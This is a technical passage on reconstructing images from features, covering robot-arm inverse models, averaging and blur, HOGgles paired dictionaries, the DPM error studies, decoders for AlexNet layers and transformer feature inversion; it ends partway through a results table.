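Researchers in robotics met this problem long before anyone inverted an image network. The angles of a robot's joints determine the position of its hand, but several sets of angles can put the hand in the same place. To put the hand at a given point, an engineer needs the inverse, from position to angles. One way to learn it is to make the robot perform random movements, record where the hand ends up, and train a network to predict the movement from the result. Hoffmann (2005) describes this procedure, called direct inverse modelling, in *Feed-forward networks as internal models*. Training a network on pairs of representations and images is the same procedure.

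The average of the solutions seen in training may not itself be a solution unless they form a convex set. D'Souza and colleagues credit this convexity condition to Jordan and Rumelhart, who analysed the failure in 1992. The solutions for robot arms usually don't form a convex set. Bishop used an arm with two segments, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. To reach a target 0.917 units from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend 60 degrees away from straight, in either direction. The average of the two postures is a straight arm, which puts the hand 1.0 units from the shoulder, beyond the target. In an example from *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* (Rolf and colleagues, 2010), three postures of a two-joint arm put the hand at the same height, but their average puts it at a different height.

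A better network would not solve this, because the error comes from averaging over all the solutions. Ghahramani (1994) showed this in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, using an arm with three joints and a full reach of 2.5 units, 1,000 training pairs and 200 test positions. A network trained with squared error missed the targets by 1.211 units (root mean square), and a coarse search over its settings did not help. He then fitted a mixture of 60 Gaussian distributions to the joint angles and hand positions together. Taking the conditional mean from this model, which averages over all the solutions, gave an error of 1.128, hardly better than the network. Drawing a random solution from the same model gave 0.247, and averaging only within its most probable component gave 0.134, so the model had learned enough about the arm to control it.

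In his second case, he simulated a vocal tract and tried to recover the position and constriction of the tongue from the first three resonance frequencies of the sound. The average error in the reproduced frequencies was 169.9 Hz with the conditional mean and 15.6 Hz with the single component. The multiple solutions here came from symmetries of the vocal tract rather than surplus joints. This is closer to what happens with images, where mirrored or shifted arrangements can leave a representation unchanged.

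Bishop showed the effect with one input number and one output number. He generated 1,000 points from x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) plus a little noise. A network with five hidden units learned to predict x from t very well. A network with 20 hidden units, trained on the same points to predict t from x, fitted badly, and this was his best result after some careful optimisation. Middle values of x each correspond to three separate ranges of t, and the network's curve passes between them.

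D'Souza and colleagues avoided the problem by also giving the model the robot's current posture. Near a given posture, hand velocity is a linear function of joint velocities, so the average of several joint movements that produce the same hand velocity also produces it. Jordan and Rumelhart themselves solved the problem by training the inverse through a model of the forward system, so that the error depends on where the hand ends up, not on which joint angles put it there.

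### What an average looks like in an image

When the uncertain quantity is a position, this averaging produces blur. Suppose a strip of eight pixels is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and the representation records that the edge is near the middle but not exactly where, so that the bright part is equally likely to start at pixel 3, 4, 5 or 6.

| Strip | Pixel values | Expected squared error if the inverse returns it |
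|---|---|---|
| Bright from pixel 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| Bright from pixel 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Bright from pixel 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Bright from pixel 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| Average of the four | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |

Every possible strip has a sharp edge, but the answer with the lowest error is a ramp. Its error of 0.625 is the sum of the variances of pixels 3, 4 and 5, which are 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875. Because each pixel in this artificial case can only be 0 or 1, a grey value is exactly the probability that the pixel is bright, so 0.25 means 25%. Bishop makes the same observation about classifiers, for which averaging is harmless because the average of many yes-or-no labels is a probability. In a real photograph, a mid-grey pixel could equally show a surface that really is grey.

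The ramp also loses the relationship between pixels. In all four strips, if pixel 4 is bright then pixel 5 is bright too. The average keeps only the mean value of each pixel, which is not enough to tell whether the original strips had a sharp edge in an uncertain place or a soft edge in a known place.

An inverse that picked one of the four strips at random would have an expected squared error of 1.25, twice that of the ramp. The factor of two holds in general, because the original and the random pick vary around the average independently and by the same amount, so their variances add. *PRISM* (2026) proves this for samplers that draw from the correct distribution. According to *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), the estimate with the least error generally does not have the statistics of real images, while a random draw from the images consistent with the data does, but with a higher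 error. A method can therefore score worse on pixel error because its pictures look real.

*Noise2Noise* points out that replacing squared error with absolute error changes the answer from the mean to the median. Pixel 3 of the strip is dark in three cases out of four, so its median is 0, and the median of pixel 5 is 1. Pixel 4 is bright in half the cases, so any value from 0 to 1 does equally well there. A sharp edge at pixel 4 or 5 is now among the best answers, with an expected absolute error of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for the ramp. In the example with the maximum unit and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the median is (0, 2), which is a valid input.

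This works only if one possibility has the majority at each pixel. Suppose a single bright pixel is equally likely to be in any of three places. Each of the three pixels is dark two times out of three, so the median strip is completely dark, whereas the mean would show a faint smear. A thin line in an uncertain position, such as a whisker or an overhead cable, could disappear from a reconstruction in this way even though the representation recorded that it was there.

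### Blur as a measure of lost information

Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret the amount of blur as a measure of the representation's invariance, that is, how much an image can vary while its representation stays the same. This is right for an ideal inverse, in the sense that its expected squared error equals the variance among images that share a representation. By Bishop's formula, an actual inverse's error on new photographs is this variance plus the error that better training would have removed, and we can't tell from the total alone how much comes from each.

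Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and restore it. These had the same layers as their AlexNet inversions, but training adjusted the AlexNet part as well. Restoring the image from CONV1 gave a rather high error, and the best results came from CONV4. Yet CONV4 is computed from CONV1, so it can't contain anything about the image that CONV1 has lost. An ideal decoder for CONV1 could start by computing the layers up to CONV4 and would then do at least as well. So some of the blur in the CONV1 pictures was due to the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox's explanation is that deeper networks can learn a better prior, which makes the images slightly sharper.

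A restored detail is therefore stronger evidence than a blurred one. If an inverse consistently restores a detail correctly in photographs outside its training set, the detail can be inferred from the representation together with what is typical of photographs. A blurred detail is ambiguous, because the representation may have lost it or the inverse may have failed to extract it. A weak inverse will return blurred pictures even from an injective representation, which has no remaining variance.

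Even with a perfect inverse, blur measures variance in pixel values, which is a poor guide to how much information is missing. In the strip with the uncertain edge, two yes-or-no answers are missing (enough to choose among four positions), and the expected squared error is 0.625. If a strip is instead either completely dark or completely bright, with equal chance, only one yes-or-no answer is missing, but every pixel has a variance of 0.25 and the expected squared error rises to 2.0.

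There is a mathematical link between the two, but it runs in one direction. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) quotes a standard inequality for estimating a continuous quantity X from data Y:

E[(X̂ − X)²] ≥ e^(2h(X|Y)) / (2πe)

Here X̂ is any estimate, and h(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, which measures how spread out X still is once Y is known. If this entropy is high, the error must be large. But the error can also be large when the entropy is very low, for instance when X lies close to one of two values that are far apart.

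Variance also doesn't match what matters to a viewer. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a representation leaves the overall brightness of a photograph uncertain by 0.1 in either direction. Over the 154,587 values of an AlexNet input, this adds about 1,546 to the expected squared error. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels that is equally likely to be black or white adds only 75, about a twentieth as much. Yet the patch might decide whether an eye is open or which digit is on a house, while many viewers would overlook the change in brightness. Getting the patch right would reduce a squared-error training loss only slightly, so when an imperfect inverse blurs something that the representation kept, it is most likely to be a small, meaningful detail.

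## Inverting features with paired dictionaries

Paired dictionary learning builds a picture from a few stored image fragments instead of averaging all the photographs that match the features. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) developed it in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* to learn why HOG-based object detectors make mistakes. The method's usual name, HOGgles, comes from the 2013 conference version. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* extended it in 2015 to deep networks and to several pictures per feature vector.

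### One code for two dictionaries

A dictionary here is a matrix whose columns are called atoms. Each atom of the image dictionary U is a small image patch, and the matching column of the feature dictionary V holds the HOG values that usually go with that patch. A code α lists the weights used to combine the atoms. Training fits the two dictionaries so that the same code approximately rebuilds both a patch, x ≈ Uα, and its features, Φ(x) ≈ Vα. To invert a new representation Φ₀, the algorithm finds a code for which Vα is close to Φ₀ and returns the image Uα.

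Given training patches x₁, x₂ and so on, the 2015 version chooses U, V and one code αᵢ per patch to minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Uαᵢ‖² + ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Vαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ ), with ‖U‖² ≤ ψ₁ and ‖V‖² ≤ ψ₂

The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch, and the second is the error in its rebuilt features. Both contain the same αᵢ, which forces each image atom to correspond to its feature atom. ‖αᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalising it sets most of them to exactly zero. Without the limits on U and V, the algorithm could make every atom ten times larger and every weight ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without improving any reconstruction. Joining each patch and its features into one vector turns the task into ordinary dictionary learning, which standard software can solve.

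Inversion keeps the dictionaries fixed and solves only for the code:

α* = the α that minimises ‖Vα − Φ₀‖² + λ‖α‖₁, picture = Uα*

The first term makes the code fit the target features, and λ sets how much fit the algorithm gives up for a sparser code. The 2012 version caps ‖α‖₁ instead of penalising it, which is equivalent for a suitable λ. Neither training nor inversion uses derivatives of HOG.

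Vondrick and colleagues trained about 1,000 atoms on about a million samples. Training took a few hours, and each inversion then took less than two seconds on a four-core processor. Training on larger patches was impractical, so they used patches of 5 by 5 HOG cells. For a bigger picture, the algorithm inverts every 5-by-5 patch separately and averages the results where patches overlap. This brings back some averaging, which blurs an edge if neighbouring patches place it slightly differently.

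### Why sparse codes give sharper pictures

Suppose a descriptor has only two numbers, the strengths of the vertical and horizontal edges in a patch. V has three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The corresponding patches in U show a vertical edge, a horizontal edge and a corner. The feature vector to invert is (1, 1).

Three weights have to match two numbers, so infinitely many codes fit the numbers exactly. These codes all have the form (1 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t), where t is the weight of the corner.

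| Code | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Of all exact codes, the one that uses only the corner has the smallest sum of absolute values, and the mixture of all three atoms has the smallest sum of squares. A sparse penalty therefore produces one strong corner, while a squared penalty overlays a faint vertical edge, a faint horizontal edge and a corner. The same happened with real images, where a squared penalty also works but tends to give blurrier pictures, according to *Visualizing Object Detection Features*.

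Squaring favours mixtures because it penalises large weights disproportionately. One weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, but two weights of 0.5 give a total penalty of only 0.5. With absolute values, the penalty is 1 in both cases, so the sparse penalty doesn't always prevent blur. If two atoms had identical features but showed an edge in different positions, the penalty would be the same for either atom and for any mixture of the two. The sparse penalty helps when one atom explains the features with less total weight than several would, but it can't recover a position that the features don't encode.

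### Simpler inverses for comparison

Vondrick and colleagues compared the dictionary with three other methods, one of which was exemplar LDA (linear discriminant analysis). Exemplar LDA treats the target Φ₀ as the only example of an object class and computes a detector for it, w = Σ⁻¹(Φ₀ − μ), from the mean μ and covariance Σ of HOG features in a large database. It then scores every window in the database and averages the pixels of the best matches. These matches are usually the wrong kind of object, but each shares some shapes with the target. The method is slow because it searches the whole database for every inversion.

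Ridge regression computes the picture with a single formula:

picture = Σ_XΦ Σ_ΦΦ⁻¹ (Φ₀ − μ_Φ) + μ_X

μ_X and μ_Φ are the average image and the average feature vector, Σ_ΦΦ is the covariance of the features with one another, and Σ_XΦ is the covariance of the pixels with the features. The formula starts from the average image and adjusts each pixel according to how far the target features are from their average. In practice, Vondrick and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix so that the inverse exists. They derive the formula by assuming that images and features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, in which case the most likely image is also the conditional mean. Their pictures were blurred, because an edge can move within a HOG cell without changing the descriptor.

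A paired dictionary with a squared penalty has almost the same form. The best code then has a closed-form solution, and the picture is UVᵀ(VVᵀ + λI)⁻¹Φ₀, where I is the identity matrix. This is a fixed matrix applied to the features, with UVᵀ in place of Σ_XΦ. With a sparse penalty, no single matrix works for every target, because the set of active atoms changes with the target.

Direct optimisation is the only one of the four methods that recomputes HOG from its candidate pictures. Vondrick and colleagues first tried gradient descent with numerically estimated derivatives. The results were poor, probably because HOG is sensitive to noise and the search often gets stuck in local minima. They then restricted the picture to a weighted sum of edge-like filters of different sizes and positions. To find the weights, they used coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, from several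 random starting points.

Researchers had already inverted other descriptors. *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez, 2011) reconstructs an unknown photograph from its SIFT descriptors. For each descriptor, the method finds the database patch with the most similar descriptor, then blends these patches together. It also needs the position and shape of every described region. Reconstructions of buildings and text were better than those of people. *From Bits to Images* (d'Angelo, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) inverts BRIEF and FREAK descriptors without a database. Each bit in these descriptors records which of two blurred spots in a patch is brighter. Since the locations of the spots are known, the method can solve for a patch that agrees with the bits and has few nonzero wavelet coefficients, as natural images generally do. d'Angelo and colleagues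 thought the approach was unlikely to work for SIFT, whose histograms discard exact locations.

### Why pixel scores and human judgements disagree

Vondrick and colleagues compared the four methods on objects from PASCAL VOC 2011, a photograph collection with 20 labelled object categories. They measured pixel accuracy by normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and ignores overall brightness and contrast. They also showed inversions of 2,000 windows to online workers who had passed a training course and an exam, and asked them to choose the category. Three workers saw each window. The study included the glyph, the standard black-and-white drawing of a HOG descriptor.

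| Picture | Pixel correlation | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar LDA | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| Direct optimisation | 0.620 | 35.5% |
| Paired dictionary | 0.637 | 38.3% |
| HOG glyph | – | 19.1% |
| Chance | – | 5.0% |

Of the four inversions, exemplar LDA and ridge regression score best on pixels but worst in the human test. Both return averages. In the eight-pixel strip example, the blurred ramp has an average correlation of 0.86 with the four possible strips, while the best sharp strip reaches only 0.78. But a viewer can still recognise a chair from sharp edges in slightly the wrong place. Exemplar LDA was also at a disadvantage in the human test because Vondrick and colleagues removed the target's category from its database, so none of the pictures it averaged showed the right kind of object.

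The paired dictionary's lead over direct optimisation was small and uneven. It had the highest recognition rate of the four methods in 11 categories, and direct optimisation led in the other nine. For cats, the rate was 19.9% with the paired dictionary and 38.1% with direct optimisation. For bicycles, the glyph was recognised more often than either, perhaps because wheels produce an unusual circular pattern of strokes. Doctoral students in computer vision recognised 23.3% of the glyphs, so experience with HOG improved recognition less than giving online workers a better picture did.

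Categories that people recognised easily in the inversions also tended to be easy for a HOG-based detector (rank correlation 0.77). Vondrick and colleagues conclude that people can predict a detector's performance by looking at the inversions. But a category with a distinctive outline would be easier for both people and the detector, even if the inversions had little in common with what the detector uses.

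### Detail the dictionary misses

Mahendran and Vedaldi later measured the re-encoding error of the dictionary's pictures, dividing it by the average distance between the HOG vectors of different test photographs. The error was 66% for HOGgles and 28% for their own gradient method, so the dictionary's pictures are far from exact pre-images. HOGgles took two to three seconds per picture, while the gradient method took 60. A trained network later also had a lower pixel error than the dictionary.

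The inversion objective allows such a mismatch because it compares Φ₀ with Vα and never computes Φ(Uα), the features of the finished picture. Vα and Φ(Uα) can differ a lot because HOG isn't linear. For example, doubling α doubles both the picture's contrast and the predicted features Vα, but HOG's normalisation leaves the picture's actual features almost unchanged.

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* also describes a greedy search that draws triangles of random size, position, rotation and brightness, and keeps each one only if it improves the reconstruction. After a few days, the search produced a picture with finer detail than the dictionary's, so some of the detail missing from the dictionary's picture was still present in the HOG features. The search is far too slow for large experiments, but it needs neither derivatives nor training pairs.

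Inversions were reasonably clear for descriptors of 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells, but blurred for those of 5 by 5 cells. Vondrick and colleagues attribute the blur to small descriptors being more invariant.

### Are the features to blame for a detector's mistakes?

Much of the interest in HOGgles came from what it seemed to reveal about the deformable part model (DPM), a detector that combines a template for a whole object with templates for parts that can shift. DPMs using HOG features won the main object detection competitions before neural networks replaced them, according to *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018).

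Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of DPM's highest-scoring false alarms. DPM had mistaken water for a car, cherries for people and buses for chairs, and in the inversions these false alarms looked like real cars, people and chairs. Because HOG amplifies faint edges, inverting the features of a photograph of a man in a dark room also revealed a lamp post and a chair behind him that were invisible in the photograph. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG itself was causing the false alarms, and that better learning algorithms or larger datasets would probably not remove them.

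The pictures alone are weak evidence that HOG causes these false detections. DPM gave the windows high scores because their features matched its templates, so their inversions should resemble the object whatever caused the error. The features may still contain differences that DPM fails to use, and an inverse with a large re-encoding error could hide them. HOG is clearly responsible only if an ordinary photograph of a car has nearly the same descriptor as the water that DPM mistook for one. An artificial image would not be enough, because one can construct two very different images with almost identical descriptors. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite an experiment by Tatu and colleagues that did this for SIFT by adding structured noise that natural images very rarely contain.

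Viewers may also see objects that the features do not contain. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues later used HOGgles to study viewers' expectations in *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014). They generated 150,000 random feature vectors, inverted them and asked online workers which pictures showed a given object, such as a car. None of the pictures did, yet the average of the vectors the workers chose for "car" looked like a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. The average for a sports ball was red for workers in India and brown or orange for workers in the United States, which may reflect the colours of cricket balls, basketballs and American footballs.

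To estimate how well a perfect learning algorithm could do with HOG, Vondrick and colleagues asked people to classify image windows from their HOG inversions. They inverted about 5,000 of DPM's top detections per category, about 20% of them correct, and had 25 people judge each one. People ranked the windows about as well as DPM for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. They outperformed DPM most on cats. People who saw the original photographs of chairs instead were almost always right. Vondrick and colleagues took these results as a sign that DPM was already close to the limit of what HOG allows.

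That conclusion assumes that the picture contains the same information as the features. An algorithm that reads HOG directly might use information that the inversion lost and the viewers never saw, so the human scores are a lower limit on what is possible. The test also left out every object that DPM had missed. As Vondrick and colleagues acknowledge, the test can rank detectors but can't measure their full performance.

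A more direct test keeps HOG and changes the learning algorithm or the amount of data. *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) did this with about ten times the usual number of training examples for 11 PASCAL categories. Detectors built from separate templates stopped improving after about ten templates with 100 examples each. Detectors whose templates share parts did significantly better on the same HOG features, so the model rather than the features had limited performance. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) found that more data helped some learning algorithms much more than others. A DPM for cars was only 1% better with the whole training set than with a third of it, while an ensemble with one detector per training example kept improving.

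The opposite test is to keep the learning algorithm and replace the features. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a DPM on the output of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. It significantly outperformed DPMs trained on HOG features, although some details of the training procedure also changed. AlexNet had learned its features from ImageNet's labelled photographs, so replacing the features also brought in more data. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* reports that an earlier attempt at the same replacement did far better than a DPM on HOG but considerably worse than R-CNN, a detector built around a neural network.

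HOG therefore limited detection, but better learning algorithms could still improve it without replacing HOG. None of these experiments examined the false alarms that Vondrick and colleagues had inverted, so HOG may have caused some of those and DPM others.

### Returning several different pictures

A single inversion can't show how much an image could change without changing its features. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* therefore adds a penalty for similarity, so that the algorithm returns a set of different pictures x₁, …, x_N for one target. Ideally, they would minimise

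Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀‖² + γ Σ_{j<i} (xᵢᵀAxⱼ)²

The first sum keeps every picture's features close to the target features. The second compares each pair of pictures, and γ sets how much accuracy the algorithm gives up for variety. The matrix A determines which differences count, such as those in pixel values, edges or average colours, and can restrict the comparison to one part of the picture.

If A compares pixels directly, the two-pixel picture (1, −1) has a product of 2 with an identical copy and −2 with its negative. Squaring gives both a penalty of 4, so the algorithm can't meet the variety requirement by returning a photographic negative. The picture (1, 1) has a product of 0 with (1, −1), so its penalty is 0.

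Solving for all the pictures at once is difficult, so the algorithm finds them one at a time. It replaces Φ(xᵢ) with Vαᵢ and xᵢ with Uαᵢ, keeps the sparse penalty, and adds a penalty for similarity to each earlier picture. The similarity terms are quadratic in αᵢ, so standard sparse-coding software can still solve the problem, usually in a few seconds per picture. With γ = 0, the method reduces to the original one.

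The main test used 2,000 object windows and AlexNet's pool5 features, the output of the pooling step after the last convolutional layer. Penalising similar colours produced the most variety for a given difference in features. In one example, the colours of a cat and the floor changed slightly from picture to picture. Penalising similar edges shifted outlines slightly. Adding random noise to the target features usually gave nearly identical pictures, and forbidding the atoms used in earlier pictures gave results that did not match the features well.

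One measure was the ratio of the second picture's distance from the target features to the first picture's. A ratio of 1 means the two pictures fit the target equally closely, though both fits could be poor. The algorithm can only combine the dictionary's atoms, so it may miss variations that the features would allow. It also searches for whatever kind of difference scores highly under A, and the resulting set doesn't show how common each variant is among real photographs.

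All the pictures from AlexNet were blurred but kept rough shapes and colours. Much of the blur probably comes from the dictionary, because Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the same layer by gradient descent and got more detailed pictures, which they considered photographically faithful, if somewhat fuzzy.

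## Training a network to invert another network

A neural network can learn a much more flexible mapping from features to pixels than a paired dictionary, which can only combine the patches it has stored. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained such networks, called decoders, for HOG, SIFT, LBP and every layer of AlexNet. Other researchers have since applied the same procedure to transformers.

### The procedure

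The network being inverted stays frozen and only supplies features. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed its features for ImageNet's training photographs, chose a decoder whose first layers suited the shape of those features, and trained it to minimise squared pixel error. Training took 15 passes through the photographs for the shallower decoders and up to 60 for the deeper ones. They then measured the error on photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which they had not used for training.

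Their error measure divides the distance between a photograph and its reconstruction by N, the average distance between two test photographs:

normalised error = average of ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖ / N

A perfect decoder scores 0. One that always returned the average photograph, regardless of the features, would score about 0.7, because the average squared distance between two random photographs is twice the average squared distance from a photograph to the mean.

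### From 1,000 class scores to a picture

The decoder for FC8 turns a list of values into a grid of pixels. It starts with three fully connected layers, followed by five up-convolutional layers that each double the width and height of their input. An up-convolutional layer replaces every value with a 2-by-2 block that has the original value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then slides 5-by-5 filters over the enlarged map, which fills the gaps using nearby values.

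| Step | Shape of the output | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| FC8 scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each | 4,096 |
| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 | 4,096 |
| Up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 | 16,384 |
| Up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| Up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 |
| Up-convolution 5 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 |

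The fully connected layers contain about 37.7 million of the decoder's 40.4 million weights and have to learn which combinations of class scores go with which colours in which part of the picture. Each position in the 4-by-4 grid corresponds roughly to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the final picture, and the later layers add finer structure.

The output is 128 pixels wide, compared with 227 for AlexNet's input. Dosovitskiy and Brox sometimes predicted smaller images to save time and enlarged them before measuring the error. The FC8 pictures would therefore lack the finest detail even if FC8 contained it.

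Features that already form a grid need a decoder that starts differently. The CONV5 decoder applies three ordinary convolutional layers to the 6-by-6 grid before enlarging it to a picture 192 pixels wide. The HOG decoder has two branches. One shrinks the 32-by-32 grid of cells to 4 by 4 and enlarges it again, which combines information from distant parts of the image. The other keeps the full resolution to preserve local detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox found the shrinking branch crucial for estimating overall brightness.

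SIFT produces a list of keypoints whose length varies from image to image, so the keypoints were first arranged on a grid of 4-by-4-pixel cells. A cell with a keypoint holds 133 numbers: 128 for the descriptor and five for the keypoint's orientation, scale and position within the cell. Empty cells contain zeros.

### Why the decoder wins on pixel error

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder had a normalised error of 0.24 on HOG, 0.28 on SIFT and 0.38 on LBP. On HOG, the error was 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient method. Dosovitskiy and Brox expected their decoder to have the lowest error, because it is the only one of the three methods trained to minimise pixel error. The gradient method searches for an image with matching features, and may return any of the many images whose HOG features match about equally well. The decoder returns the average of those images, which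 has the lowest expected pixel error.

The ranking of inversion methods depends on how error is measured. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had a much lower re-encoding error than HOGgles, but almost the same pixel error. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) compared the methods on AlexNet and found that the gradient method had lower feature error, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder had lower pixel error. For one layer, a decoder trained only to match images had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. Adding a feature comparison to the training loss raised the pixel error to 55% and lowered the feature error to 48%. Pixel error is the right measure when the goal is the best guess at the original photograph, but it doesn't measure how well a picture matches the representation.

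The decoder is also much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image on a GPU, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their method. But each layer needs its own decoder, which must be trained first. Training takes sixty passes through ImageNet, or about 72 million images, so the method saves time only for someone who wants to invert many images.

### What AlexNet's layers keep

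Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very similar to the originals, though they gradually lose fine detail in later layers. The error roughly doubles from CONV5 to FC6, where the representation is no longer arranged in a grid and shrinks from 9,216 numbers to 4,096. Reconstructions from FC7 and FC8 are blurry but still have the right colours and show large objects in roughly the right places.

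Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from these layers are sharper but have lost the colours and positions. The two findings are compatible because the gradient method accepts any image with nearly the right features, even one in the wrong colours, whereas the decoder returns the colours that usually accompany those features in photographs. FC8 preserves enough information to predict the colours of an ordinary photograph, but other images with the same FC8 output may have different colours.

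Dosovitskiy and Brox tested colour with a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. The decoder could reproduce the colour precisely from FC8. The blue apple is the most informative case, because a decoder that relied only on what apples usually look like would not have made it blue.

They then edited the FC8 scores before decoding them. Setting the five largest to zero made little difference to the picture, so most of the information must be in the scores of the other 995 classes. They also tried keeping only the five largest scores. That test is harder to interpret because the decoder had trained only on complete sets of scores, so a poor picture, unlike a good one, could simply result from the edited input being different from the training data.

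Dosovitskiy and Brox also replaced all the nonzero activations in a layer with a single value, chosen to keep the feature vector's length the same. In FC6, this hardly affected the reconstructions. Nearly everything the decoder used was therefore in the pattern of active and inactive units, which takes only 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage, even though AlexNet had been trained with such random deletions (dropout). When they instead removed the weakest half of the active units and gave the rest a single value, the reconstructions from FC6 and FC7 were only slightly worse. They suggest that the exact activations may mainly indicate how important each unit is.

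### Separating lost information from a weak decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same architecture and number of features as the original pairs of AlexNet and decoder, but they adjusted AlexNet's layers as well as the decoder's. Comparing the autoencoders with the original pairs helps to separate detail that the representation lost from detail that the decoder could not reproduce.

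The autoencoder reconstructed images from CONV5 almost perfectly. A decoder of this design can therefore produce an almost perfect image from 9,216 suitable numbers, so the worse images from the original AlexNet must be due to what its CONV5 numbers contain or how they encode it. The autoencoders' reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but much less than AlexNet's. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the difference between the autoencoders' reconstruction error and AlexNet's as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet lost because it had learned to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

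The gap probably overestimates this loss. An autoencoder's features are trained to suit its decoder, while AlexNet may keep the same detail in a form that the decoder can't extract. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) supports this view. Its more powerful inversion model recovered much more visual detail from classifiers' class scores, and the paper attributes the earlier blurred results to the decoder rather than to information missing from the scores. A more powerful model can also add convincing detail that wasn't in the scores. However, one trained on ImageNet to invert an adversarially trained classifier also worked on other datasets without retraining, which would be unlikely if it mostly filled in typical ImageNet content.

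The information an encoder loses can be calculated exactly when the problem is small enough. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this for the 512 possible 3 by 3 patches of black or white pixels. For many small encoders, it compares how much information each retains about the patches with how well decoders restore them. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the best possible decoder, 0.90 for one that included a small neural network and 0.85 for a linear one. Even the linear decoder ranked the encoders mostly correctly, but small differences between two layers could be due to the decoder.

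### Colour and brightness that the features lack

Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG, SIFT and LBP from greyscale photographs, so the colours in the reconstructions came from the decoder's image prior, which supplies typical colours and was sometimes clearly wrong. The decoders for the three descriptors usually produced the same colours. This agreement doesn't show that the features contain colour, because decoders trained on the same photographs learn the same prior.

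The HOG decoder also made dark regions dark, although HOG's normalisation removes absolute brightness. The normalisation includes a small constant that could have left a trace of the original brightness in the features, so Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the decoder on the input image multiplied by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder was not using such a trace. They suggest that it adds up the brightness changes across the image, distinguishes real edges from noise and recognises what the picture shows. Adding up the changes uses information that HOG contains, whereas recognising the content relies on the prior.

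A researcher can test whether a property comes from the prior by changing it in the input, recomputing the features and seeing whether the reconstruction changes too. The apple's reconstruction changed colour in this test, so FC8 must have encoded the colour.

A decoder also returns a picture when the features don't come from a photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each feature independently from the values it took across 4,096 images. The pictures decoded from CONV5 looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers looked much more realistic. Because the random features described no real scene, this realism shows how strong the decoder's prior was. The autoencoders' decoders produced much less realistic pictures from random features.

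### Decoders for vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates the tokens, using attention to combine information across them. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a common version turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 by 14 tokens of 768 numbers each. That is 150,528 numbers, the same as in the image. If the decoder receives all the tokens, it still has the spatial grid, which AlexNet loses between CONV5 and FC6.

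Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, inverted ViT, two related classifiers (Swin and DeiT III) and the object detector DETR. DETR runs the image through a convolutional network, then a transformer encoder, and finally a second transformer that picks out the objects. To save computation, Rathjens and colleagues trained a separate inverse for each part of a network to predict that part's input from its output, then chained these inverses together. For DETR, the chain needed 96 million weights, while conventional inverses for all the stages needed 358 million.

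The table compares the two approaches. The last two columns show how well the original network performed on the reconstructions, measured by accuracy for the classifiers and average precision (from 0 to 1) for DETR.

| Representation | Squared error, single inverse | Squared error, chained | Performance, single inverse | Performance, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, encoder | 0.0075 | 0.0094 | 60% | 60% |
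| DeiT III, encoder | 0.0048 | 0.0112 | 67% | 67% |
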